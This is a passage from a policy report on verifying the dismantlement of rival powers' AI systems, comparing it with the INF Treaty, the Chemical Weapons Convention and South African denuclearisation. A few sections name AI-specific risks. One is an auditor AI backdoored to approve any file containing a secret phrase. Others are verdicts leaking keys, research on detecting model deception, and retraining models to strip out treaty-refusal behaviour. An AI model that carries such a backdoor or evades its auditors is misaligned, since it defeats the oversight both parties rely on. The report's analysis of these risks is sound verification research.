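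The state might send the wrong people to be interviewed. Baker and colleagues suggest checking interviewees' names against publications and social media, and testing whether they know what someone in their job should know. Harack and colleagues argue that a legal duty to tell the truth is no reason to believe the answers, since the state can keep the people who know the facts away from the interviewers.

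*Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It would let an international agency interview researchers who used to work on topics the treaty bans, monitor where they live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures are meant to stop research, but they could also help after dismantlement. For example, inspectors could investigate if several of a country's leading AI engineers left for an employer that nobody could identify.

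How practical this is depends on how many people an agency would have to follow. The article quotes David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart estimated that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chipmaking, and Scher and colleagues later estimated thousands or tens of thousands. Luan was describing potential leaders, while the larger figures include everyone who could make a useful contribution. An agency could track 150 people, but hardly tens of thousands, and universities train more experts every year.

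Some specialists are easier to track because they work in small fields. A power that wanted to run a hidden model on declared chips might need hardware security experts to defeat the controls. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and that the few best groups all know each other.

A joint successor would make it somewhat easier to track researchers, because it would probably employ many leading researchers from both countries, and their foreign colleagues would notice if they left. But tracking known researchers would not rule out a second, secret team. Harack and colleagues also warn that a state may consider it a security risk to reveal where its key people live and work, and that liberal countries would find it politically difficult to restrict personal freedom severely.

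Intelligence agencies can look for a secret AI team without the rival state's permission. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests watching a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour and investigating companies that may be fronts. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, and defectors exposed secret weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq. But publishing such evidence may reveal its source, so a state may know about a violation and be unable to prove it to anyone else.

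*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more valuable because AI will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. But it adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which could hinder those officers' work.

### Finding enough inspectors

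*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. The parties inspected each other 95% of the time in treaties between two countries, while an international institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time in treaties among many. The best-known resident inspectors worked under a two-party treaty. About thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. These precedents favour mutual inspection for a settlement between two powers, although the figures show what governments chose rather than how well it worked.

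Inspectors may be harder to recruit for AI than they were for missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. AI changes so quickly that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods, while the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work.

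The pay gap looks easy to close. Five hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, less than half of one percent of the $120 billion it would cost to replace 4 million H100s. Many inspectors would not need to be AI engineers, since much of the work is counting chips and checking seals. It may be harder to find experts willing to accept the conditions. Harack and colleagues suggest that people who examine a state's secret code might have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for several years after.

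Inspectors also need the right to visit the sites that evidence leads them to suspect. Under Article X, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. But a majority of the treaty's executive council must approve each visit, and each country can receive at most 20 a year. At that rate, inspecting 300 suspicious buildings in one country would take 15 years, so a settlement would need a higher limit or a much better way of choosing sites.

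### AI auditors

An AI auditor might examine secret material without passing it on to a foreign government. Both powers would check the auditor, install it on a sealed computer, and give it the owner's code, access logs and internal messages. It would follow up anything odd and release only a verdict. The two sides would then wipe its memory. Human experts could do the same job inside a guarded building, but their memories can't be wiped. For the most sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues consider having such experts live in isolation for years, but think this would rarely be workable.

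A jointly trusted AI auditor is still only a proposal, though some of its components exist. AI agents can already investigate software, and some AI chips can process data that their operator cannot read. Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be reliable enough for this work. The AI Futures Project lists this kind of auditing among the technologies it most wants to speed up.

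The main objection to an AI auditor is that somebody has to supply it. Its developer could train it to approve any file containing a secret phrase, and the other side might not discover this by examining the weights. Each power could supply its own auditor, with people investigating whenever the two disagreed, but either power might then build one that raises false alarms. The joint successor could serve instead, because both sides would have watched its training, though they might still not fully understand how it behaves. Even pass-or-fail verdicts can leak information. A few hundred are enough to reveal an encryption key, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions.

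An AI auditor sees only what the owner provides. It could compare millions of records and detect that a drive was missing from an inventory, which would make a false declaration harder to write. But an owner with a strong AI could use that AI to forge consistent records. Harack and colleagues also consider using AI to monitor key staff continuously. They warn that spies would badly want access to such a system, and that it could not show that no other staff exist.

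### Lie detection

No lie detector for people is reliable enough to settle a dispute between rival powers. Baker and colleagues think a much better one could strengthen interviews, but they don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. On balance, the AI Futures Project favors speeding up development, provided that researchers work openly enough to stop any one government or company from controlling the result.

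Even a good lie detector would flag mostly honest people if few people were lying. Suppose that inspectors interview 10,000 employees, 20 of whom know about a hidden copy, and the detector is right 95% of the time. It would flag 19 of the 20, along with about 500 honest people. A second test would cut the number of honest people flagged to about 25 if its errors were independent of the first test's. Neither test would help if the state kept the 20 away from the interviews.

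Lie detection for AI systems is a separate field that matters for AI auditors. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that nobody can fully trust tests of a model without a reliable way to detect deception. It considers methods that examine a model's internal activity more promising than those that use only its outputs. If these methods become reliable, they could help both powers trust a shared auditor, but inspectors could not use them on a model hidden from them.

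### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Each state could then show its rivals that its agents would not help it cheat, perhaps with less intrusive monitoring. Companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained partly on the international law of war. No state has yet bound its agents to a treaty in this way, and the article says serious technical, legal and political obstacles remain.

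Baker and colleagues also mention requiring every AI that does engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. These AI whistleblowers would partly replace the human ones lost to automation. A state could remove the behaviour or use an AI that never had it, but the people who arranged this could become whistleblowers themselves. Very few people might be involved, since retraining a finished model takes little computing.

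For dismantlement, the bigger problem is that the hidden copy would be a national system trained before the treaty existed. The requirement would be more useful for the joint successor and any other AI the settlement allows. If those systems refused to design a secret data centre or falsify its records, a cheating power would have to give the work to people, who might talk, or to the hidden copy, which would run on chips that inspectors might find.

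## Missile elimination under the INF Treaty

Most of the methods described so far are proposals or prototypes, but rival powers have already dismantled a whole class of weapons while watching each other do it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years.

### The range band and the declarations

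The treaty's text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), bans ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. It names the existing types, such as the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. For a ballistic missile it doesn't name, range means the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it.

An AI agreement would probably also need to both name specific systems and set a threshold, but missile range is a better threshold than training compute. A country has to fly a missile to test it, and other countries can track the flight. A range limit also stays meaningful over time, unlike a FLOP threshold.

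The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers, support equipment and sites as of 1 November 1987. They updated the lists when the treaty took effect in June 1988 and every six months after that. Neither side could keep a banned missile outside the listed sites, except for up to 25 days in transit. A missile found at an unlisted site was therefore a violation, whatever its owner said it was for, and the same rule would work for AI chips.

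In July and August 1988, inspectors checked the lists on site. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that American teams carried out 129 of these baseline inspections and Soviet teams 31, and that the results generally matched the declarations. Inspectors also measured and weighed the missiles to set a standard for later checks.

The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Both sides had agreed to go to zero even though this required unequal reductions, and interim ceilings on warheads kept the two forces roughly balanced until then. In an AI settlement, the United States would probably have to give up more, since it has received most of the world's AI compute.

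### Destroying the missiles

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, set out how to destroy each type of missile. The owner took its missiles to one of twelve sites, where an inspector confirmed their type and number just before the work began. Workers blew up or burned the rocket stages and crushed the front sections. They sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut launchers away from the assembly joints, presumably so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. Each side could also eliminate up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s. Representatives of both sides signed a record of what they had seen destroyed.

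The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) reports that the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out its inspections under the treaty. The agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) breaks the same totals down by missile type and dates the last elimination to 12 May 1991.

Official sources disagree about the number of inspections. The fact sheet lists 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. But International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) quotes Ambassador Steven Steiner's figures of 540 American inspections and 311 by the other parties, a total of 851. Steiner's figures are probably right. The On-Site Inspection Agency's table shows 459 American inspections by June 1994, excluding factory monitoring,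 and the treaty allowed 80 more short-notice visits after that.

After one side emptied a base, the other had 60 days to make a close-out inspection. Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end, for a total of 185 over 13 years. Inspectors announced their arrival 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Moving a missile unnoticed within that hour would be difficult, but someone at an AI site would have ample time to carry out a storage drive.

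The treaty's text allows these visits only at sites that were or had been on the list, although Richter describes them as "anytime, anywhere". They could show that the declaration was correct but not that it was complete, so each side relied on national technical means to check completeness. The treaty banned interference with satellites and, for the first three years, let either side ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for permitted long-range missiles so that satellites could count the missiles inside. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against such interference in their set of 33 treaties, all in bilateral agreements. A settlement between two powers could easily include such a clause, but satellites cannot detect what a chip is computing.

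### What the owners kept

Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements. Richter notes that the treaty had no provisions for counting, verifying or dismantling warheads. The two powers gave up the missiles but kept the most valuable components, including nuclear material that they could use in other weapons. An article in Russia Matters, written when its author expected the treaty to collapse, proposed a new treaty that would limit warheads instead of missiles.

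The INF Treaty required the two sides to destroy their missiles but let them keep the warheads, which is like destroying AI chips and letting each side keep its weights. This made sense for missiles because a warhead needs something to carry it, much as weights need chips to run on. But a warhead usually needs a missile designed for it, while weights can run on any large enough group of suitable chips, including those that run the joint successor.

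A few hidden SS-20s would also have made little difference, because the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads on long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. After dismantling their AI systems, rival powers would have no comparable reserve, so a hidden system could give its owner a much larger advantage.

### Monitoring the factory gates

The Soviet Union stopped making SS-20s at its Votkinsk factory but went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. According to Richter, the two had similar stages whose lengths differed by only a few centimetres. The resident American inspectors therefore kept watch outside the factory, and the Soviet team did so at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Neither team could go inside. The inspection protocol, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, set out how they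 checked the traffic:

1. Large shipments had to use one main gate, and sensors monitored the other exits, of which there could be at most two.
2. A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, could pass without further checks.
3. If the owner declared that a larger vehicle held no such missile, inspectors could look inside, and the owner had to show that any large container was harmless.
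4. If the owner declared a permitted missile of similar size, inspectors could weigh, measure and X-ray its canister. Eight times a year, they could look inside one.

The Americans installed an X-ray machine, while the Soviet team in Utah chose scales for trucks and railcars instead. Installing the equipment took more than a year, and in March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan three railcars because the two sides had not agreed on how to operate the machine. The US Secretary of State complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries needed five days of meetings to settle the matter. The network taps proposed for AI data centres are more complicated than an X-ray machine and would handle more sensitive information, so similar disputes seem likely.

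The inspectors found a simple way to share some evidence. During visits to missile bases, the host's escorts took any photographs with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. Cankaya's optical splitters would similarly give each side a copy of the same signal.

Gate monitoring would be harder at a chip factory than at a missile factory. A carrier of 25 silicon wafers, light enough for one person to lift, can hold more than a thousand processors the size of an H100. Inspectors could not let small vehicles pass unchecked, and would probably have to count chips inside the factory. Gate monitoring would be almost irrelevant for model weights, because the owner can send them out over a cable.

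### The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union had destroyed all 239 of its declared SS-23 missiles by the end of October 1989. The following March, the Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) reported that an American military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. Soviet officials then confirmed that they had also sent missiles to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to a second Roanoke Times report (1990). The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that each of the three countries received 24 missiles, 72 in all, two years before the treaty. Those 72 were not in the declaration and made up 23% of the combined total of 311.

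The transfers may not have broken the treaty. In *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, accepted that they technically did not if they took place before the signing, because the three allies were not parties. He still thought the Soviet Union had deceived the United States. President Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders* (1991), which accompanied the annual report on Soviet noncompliance, noted that the report covered the SS-23s.

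Hyde also blamed American intelligence. In 1988 the Pentagon had estimated only that the Soviet Union had "over 75" SS-23s, so it had little basis for questioning the declared number, which rose from 200 to 239 before the treaty took effect. Hyde thought the United States would have known nothing about the undeclared missiles if Eastern Europe had not opened up. He was sceptical of arms control in general, and the photographs suggest that American intelligence might have found the missiles anyway, but the photographs came more than two years after the signing. American inspectors had worked in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1988, but they could visit only the listed Soviet sites, none of which was in Bulgaria.

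The United States had insisted on a two-party agreement, so the treaty did not bind allies on either side. West Germany separately promised to destroy its shorter-range Pershing missiles. When SS-23s were discovered in the hands of Soviet allies, the treaty gave nobody the power to remove them. Slovakia kept its missiles until 2000 and Bulgaria until 2002.

An AI settlement could close part of this gap by requiring each power to declare past transfers as well as present holdings. Under such a rule, the Soviet Union would have had to disclose the SS-23s it had transferred or make a false declaration. Inspectors could check declared chip transfers against factory and sales records, but they would have no such records for copies of model weights.

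### How the treaty ended

The treaty's ban on missiles had no end date, but the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001. After that, the parties could check on INF missiles only with satellites and other national means, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I, a separate treaty on long-range weapons.

The United States first accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile in July 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia made its own accusations. Richter points out that the two sides no longer had jointly collected data to settle the dispute. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's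 *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

Longer inspections might not have prevented this. The treaty allowed inspectors to monitor the gates only of plants connected with ballistic missiles, and it excluded missile factories from short-notice visits. Inspectors could therefore have missed a cruise missile made at another plant. Russia also still had the engineers and factories to develop new missiles after destroying the old ones.

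Twenty-three years passed between the last missile elimination and the first American accusation of a violation. An AI settlement could break down much faster. Either party could leave the INF Treaty on six months' notice, but developing and deploying a missile takes much longer than that. A power that had secretly kept its old model weights could be running them on the day it gave notice.

### Missiles, chips and weights compared

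| | Missiles | AI chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making another | Needs a large factory | Needs a very specialised factory | Takes about an hour and a spare drive |
| Hiding one | Hard, because it fills a truck or railcar | Easy, though a large working cluster needs a building, power and cooling | Easy, because it fits on a portable drive |
| Destroying one | Leaves the owner with one fewer | Leaves the owner with one fewer | Costs the owner nothing if another copy exists |
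| Testing one | Needs a flight that others can track | Can happen indoors | Can happen indoors, on a few dozen chips |
| Lawful use afterwards | None, apart from a few disabled missiles on display | Running the joint successor, and much other computing | None, unless the agreement exempts the model |
| Number to account for | 2,692 | Millions | Unknown |

Chips resemble missiles in the ways that matter most for counting, but they have many lawful uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors who find chips must still establish how the chips are being used. The INF Treaty's nearest equivalent to this problem arose when the Soviet Union converted old SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Inspectors could distinguish the two missiles with radiation detectors because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. No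 comparable instrument can yet distinguish an approved AI model from a banned one by measuring the chip from outside.

There would also be far more chips to destroy than there were missiles. The two powers destroyed about two and a half missiles a day over three years, and the American inspection agency had an annual budget of $120 million. Destroying 10 million chips in the same time would mean more than 9,000 a day, too many for inspectors to examine one by one as they did the missiles.

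## Destruction of declared chemical weapons

Chemical weapons resemble AI more closely than missiles do, because ordinary industry uses many of the same plants and some of the same chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. It bans the weapons and requires each member to destroy its stockpile in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

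According to OPCW (2023), the United States destroyed the last munition in the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. This brought the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts Russia's declared stockpile at roughly 40,000 tonnes and the American one at nearly 30,000, so the two former rivals had owned about 97% of the total.

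### How inspectors verify destruction

The procedure has four main steps:

1. The state declares its stock. The Convention's verification annex, reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, asks for the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site, a map of the bunkers and a detailed inventory that includes empty munitions.
2. Inspectors visit the stores, compare the contents with the inventory and attach seals.
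3. The state submits a plan for destroying the stock, and the OPCW agrees with it how inspectors will check the work at each plant.
4. Inspectors stay at the plant for as long as it is destroying weapons. They count or weigh what goes in, have samples analysed to confirm what it is, and check what comes out.

A state must also declare past transfers. OPCW's *Declarations* allows for incomplete records from 1946 to 1970, but the state must still provide what information it has and explain the gaps. The INF Treaty had no such rule, which is partly why the SS-23s in Eastern Europe came as a surprise.

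Destruction has to be essentially irreversible, which can take more than one stage. The American plant at Pueblo, Colorado, mixed mustard agent with hot water, which turns it mainly into thiodiglycol. A tonne of pure agent should yield about 770 kilograms of thiodiglycol, so weighing the product gives a rough check on how much agent went in. But a chemist could turn thiodiglycol back into mustard agent, so the plant then used microbes to break it down. Erasing a drive leaves no product to weigh, so inspectors can identify the file on it only before it is erased.

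The annex's rules on the *Order of destruction* are meant to protect every member's security during destruction. Members had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years of the Convention taking effect, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. Because these are percentages, large and small stocks were supposed to shrink in proportion. Rival powers could scrap AI chips on a similar timetable, but phasing would be pointless for copies of weights.

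Destroying declared chemical weapons was harder and more expensive than governments had expected. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), explains that each state pays for destroying its own weapons and for the OPCW's checks on that work. The Convention allowed one extension, to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The delay was probably tolerable because the remaining weapons stayed under inspection. Sealed chips could also be kept under inspection until they are destroyed, though less safely, because they are quicker to restart.

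### Destroying or converting the plants

Members declared 97 production plants in 14 countries. According to NACWC, they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses, and the OPCW still monitors seven of the converted plants. The OPCW inspected destruction work 2,053 times.

A converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant that does not handle the most dangerous chemicals. The owner therefore has to remove the specialised equipment, and inspectors keep a right of access for ten years after they certify the conversion.

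A data centre that switched from a national system to the joint successor would probably fail this test. The owner could change it back by loading a different file, and removing the equipment that allows this would also stop the successor from running. An AI agreement could still allow conversion, but monitoring would have to continue as long as the chips were useful.

### The general purpose criterion and the schedules

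The Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, as published by OPCW, a toxic chemical or an ingredient for making one counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This definition covers new poisons that a fixed list would miss, without banning the toxic chemicals that much of industry depends on.

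Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The convention also requires the quantity of a chemical to be consistent with its permitted purpose, so inspectors do not have to take the owner's word about its intentions. A state with 50 tonnes of nerve agent cannot plausibly say that it is for medical research.

The Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* explains that negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, history as weapons and commercial usefulness.

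| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none. A country may hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine and protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Some, for example in inks |
| 3 | Phosgene, a weapon in the First World War | Large-scale, for example in making plastics |

The schedules determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors visit, but the ban is not limited to the chemicals they list. The OPCW can also inspect some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

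The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach is probably the closest precedent for regulating a technology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. In an AI agreement, a compute threshold could determine what owners have to report, as the Convention's schedules do for chemicals, while a general clause banned any model kept as a substitute for the joint successor. That clause would cover even a small distilled model below the threshold.

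The condition about quantities would help much less with AI. There are many innocent reasons to own 100,000 chips and none to hold 50 tonnes of sarin, and a cheat needs only one copy of a model. Still, inspectors would have to judge an owner's purpose less often in a dismantlement than under most AI agreements. Once the powers have agreed to give up a particular model, possessing it is a violation whatever the owner's purpose. This is stricter than the rule for Schedule 1 chemicals, which allows each state to hold up to one tonne.

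### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Convention the next month, under pressure from Russia and the United States and the threat of American air strikes. It declared 27 production plants and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war in Syria, other countries removed the chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 plants.

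But the declaration was incomplete, as inspectors soon suspected. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors have raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that nobody had verified. Chemical attacks also continued. The OPCW found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine, and its members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons.

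Inspectors therefore knew that something was missing but could not find it. That changed after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the new government had supported 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Assad's government declared.

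In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment stored separately. Hammoud (2026) reports in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, an article from the Syrian state news agency, that some of the weapons were the same types as the rockets fired at Ghouta and the bombs dropped on two other towns in 2017. In June Syria expanded its declaration to include another production plant, an ingredient for nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites.

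In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions the OPCW had verified as destroyed since 2014. The American envoy called the bombs empty, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first rocket, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

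These additions to the declaration fall well short of the OPCW's worst fears, since they do not include tonnes of finished nerve agent. But the search is far from over, as inspectors had visited only a little over 20 of the suspected sites by late May, and samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

Even a cooperative government may be unable to give a full account. In January 2026 inspectors visited sites around Aleppo, and the Syrian army began investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one of them. Israel has bombed some sites that might have held evidence. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he doubted the declaration would ever be completely accurate.

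### Libya and Russia

Libya joined the Convention in 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his weapons of mass destruction programmes. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and had destroyed roughly half when the 2011 uprising began. Later that year the new authorities reported a stock that Gaddafi had never declared. OPCW inspectors confirmed in January 2012 that it included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and Libya finished destroying them in early 2014. The undeclared stock was much smaller than the declared one, which was held in bulk containers, but its shells were ready to fire.

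The Russian case is less clear. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret. A local woman later died after handling a perfume bottle containing the agent. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and laboratories in Germany and elsewhere found another Novichok in his samples. The OPCW confirmed the laboratory findings in both cases. Britain and several other governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

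The poisonings show that somebody had access to an undeclared agent, but not that Russia had kept a stockpile. A few milligrams of such an agent can kill, and destroying 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons did not remove the knowledge of how to make one. A competent laboratory could make a few grams for an assassination when it needed them.

The cases also show why the general purpose criterion matters. The schedules did not list Novichoks in 2018. Members added two groups of them in 2019, but the compound found in Navalny's samples was not on the new list either. Using it as a poison was still illegal, because the ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

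### Challenge inspections

Any member of the Convention with suspicions like these can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that the inspection can start with 12 hours' notice and that the accused state cannot refuse it. The OPCW's executive council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority (31 of 41 members). This is much stronger than the rule in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, which requires a majority of its council to approve each visit.

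No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to use such provisions when a great power backs the suspected violator, as Russia backed Assad. A state might also fear that a search that found nothing would seem to clear the accused, or that its request would reveal an intelligence source. After the poisonings in Salisbury and of Navalny, Britain and Germany instead asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken on their own territory. The analyses could identify the poison, but not who had made it or where.

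Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that under an AI treaty, unusual computing patterns should automatically trigger an inspection, so that nobody has to make an accusation. This would help detect large covert projects on chips that inspectors already monitor, but not a drive in storage.

A challenge inspection would also be too slow to stop someone removing model weights. The host has up to 36 hours after inspectors enter the country to bring them to the edge of the site, and can negotiate for longer over what they may see inside. That is plenty of time for someone to copy a model onto a portable drive and take it home. The Convention lets inspectors check vehicles leaving the site but exempts people and their private cars. This makes sense when inspectors are looking for tonnes of chemicals, but an AI agreement would have to allow searches of people too, as the draft treaty does.

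### How far the chemical precedent carries over

The OPCW verified the destruction of declared stocks well, even in two former rivals and a country at war, but it was less successful with undeclared stocks. Inspectors spotted many of the gaps in Syria's declaration, but the weapons were found after a change of government, as in Libya. The evidence of Russia's undeclared weapons came from their victims. Other stocks may remain hidden, so these cases cannot show how often states cheat successfully.

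Neither of these routes to discovery would be reliable for AI. A settlement between the United States and China cannot depend on either government falling. Using a hidden model might also leave much less evidence than using a nerve agent. Doctors can find traces of sarin in a victim's blood, but a battle plan or software written by a hidden model may look like the work of people or of a permitted AI.

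The Syrian operation was also worthwhile, although incomplete. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals must have limited what Assad could do, even if he kept some munitions and could make more agent. Each hidden bomb works only once, and many agents decay in storage. Verified destruction of AI chips would have a similar partial value, since a power that hid 1% of its chips would have lost the other 99%. Destroying most copies of a model's weights would have no such value, because a power could load one hidden copy onto every chip it had, whereas making another chemical shell takes fresh ingredients.

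Libya's false declaration went undetected for about seven years, and the finds of May 2026 came more than twelve years after Syria joined the Convention. A power with a hidden model could use it for that long if it also had chips to run it on.

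## Iraq, South Africa and the Soviet Union: checking that nothing was left

The hidden chemical weapons in Syria and Libya were discovered only after their governments fell. South Africa's government gave up its nuclear weapons while still in power, then helped inspectors check that it had kept nothing back.

### Rebuilding South Africa's uranium production

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list did not mention the weapons programme, and the treaty did not require it to. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying its documents. The Institute for Science and International Security reports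 that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) found no evidence that the list was incomplete. The IAEA also described its inspectors' visit to an air force range in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a corrugated metal shed that their hosts said was a store and workshop. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state nuclear corporation, later explained that South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed there in 1987 over one of its two nuclear test shafts (Stumpf 1995). If it was the same shed, the inspectors had stood above the shaft without knowing it.

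The IAEA's main task was to check whether the uranium on hand matched what the country's pilot enrichment plant had made over 15 years. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, in part of the uranium and leaves the rest depleted. Since the plant cannot create uranium-235, the amounts should balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched products + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers + losses

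According to the 1992 report and IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors did the following:

1. They collected the plant's feed and product registers, its operating logs and its electricity records from 1980 onwards. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.
2. They checked a random selection for consistency and looked closely at periods when output had changed.
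3. They calculated the uranium-235 balance.
4. They estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and compared that with the declaration.
5. After de Klerk's announcement, they audited uranium transfers to and from the weapons factory, interviewed the main staff, and compared the weapons' construction logs with dismantling lists and the numbers on surviving parts.

South Africa let inspectors visit every site they asked to see. Kelley (2023), who was the IAEA's weapons engineer there, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that inspectors had agreed not to ask about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles that might carry the weapons. Kelley estimates that checking the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, while checking the uranium accounts took hundreds.

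The depleted leftovers caused most of the trouble. The plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully, but they considered the rest almost worthless. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, put the leftovers at 370,643 kilograms, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%. The standard error on that percentage was 0.071 points, so the standard error on the amount of uranium-235 was

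370,643 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

Cochran inferred from South African statements that 88 to 105 kilograms of uranium-235 were unaccounted for, enough for about two more weapons of the South African design. This amount was well within the measurement error, so the missing uranium could have been in the leftover material or in a vault.

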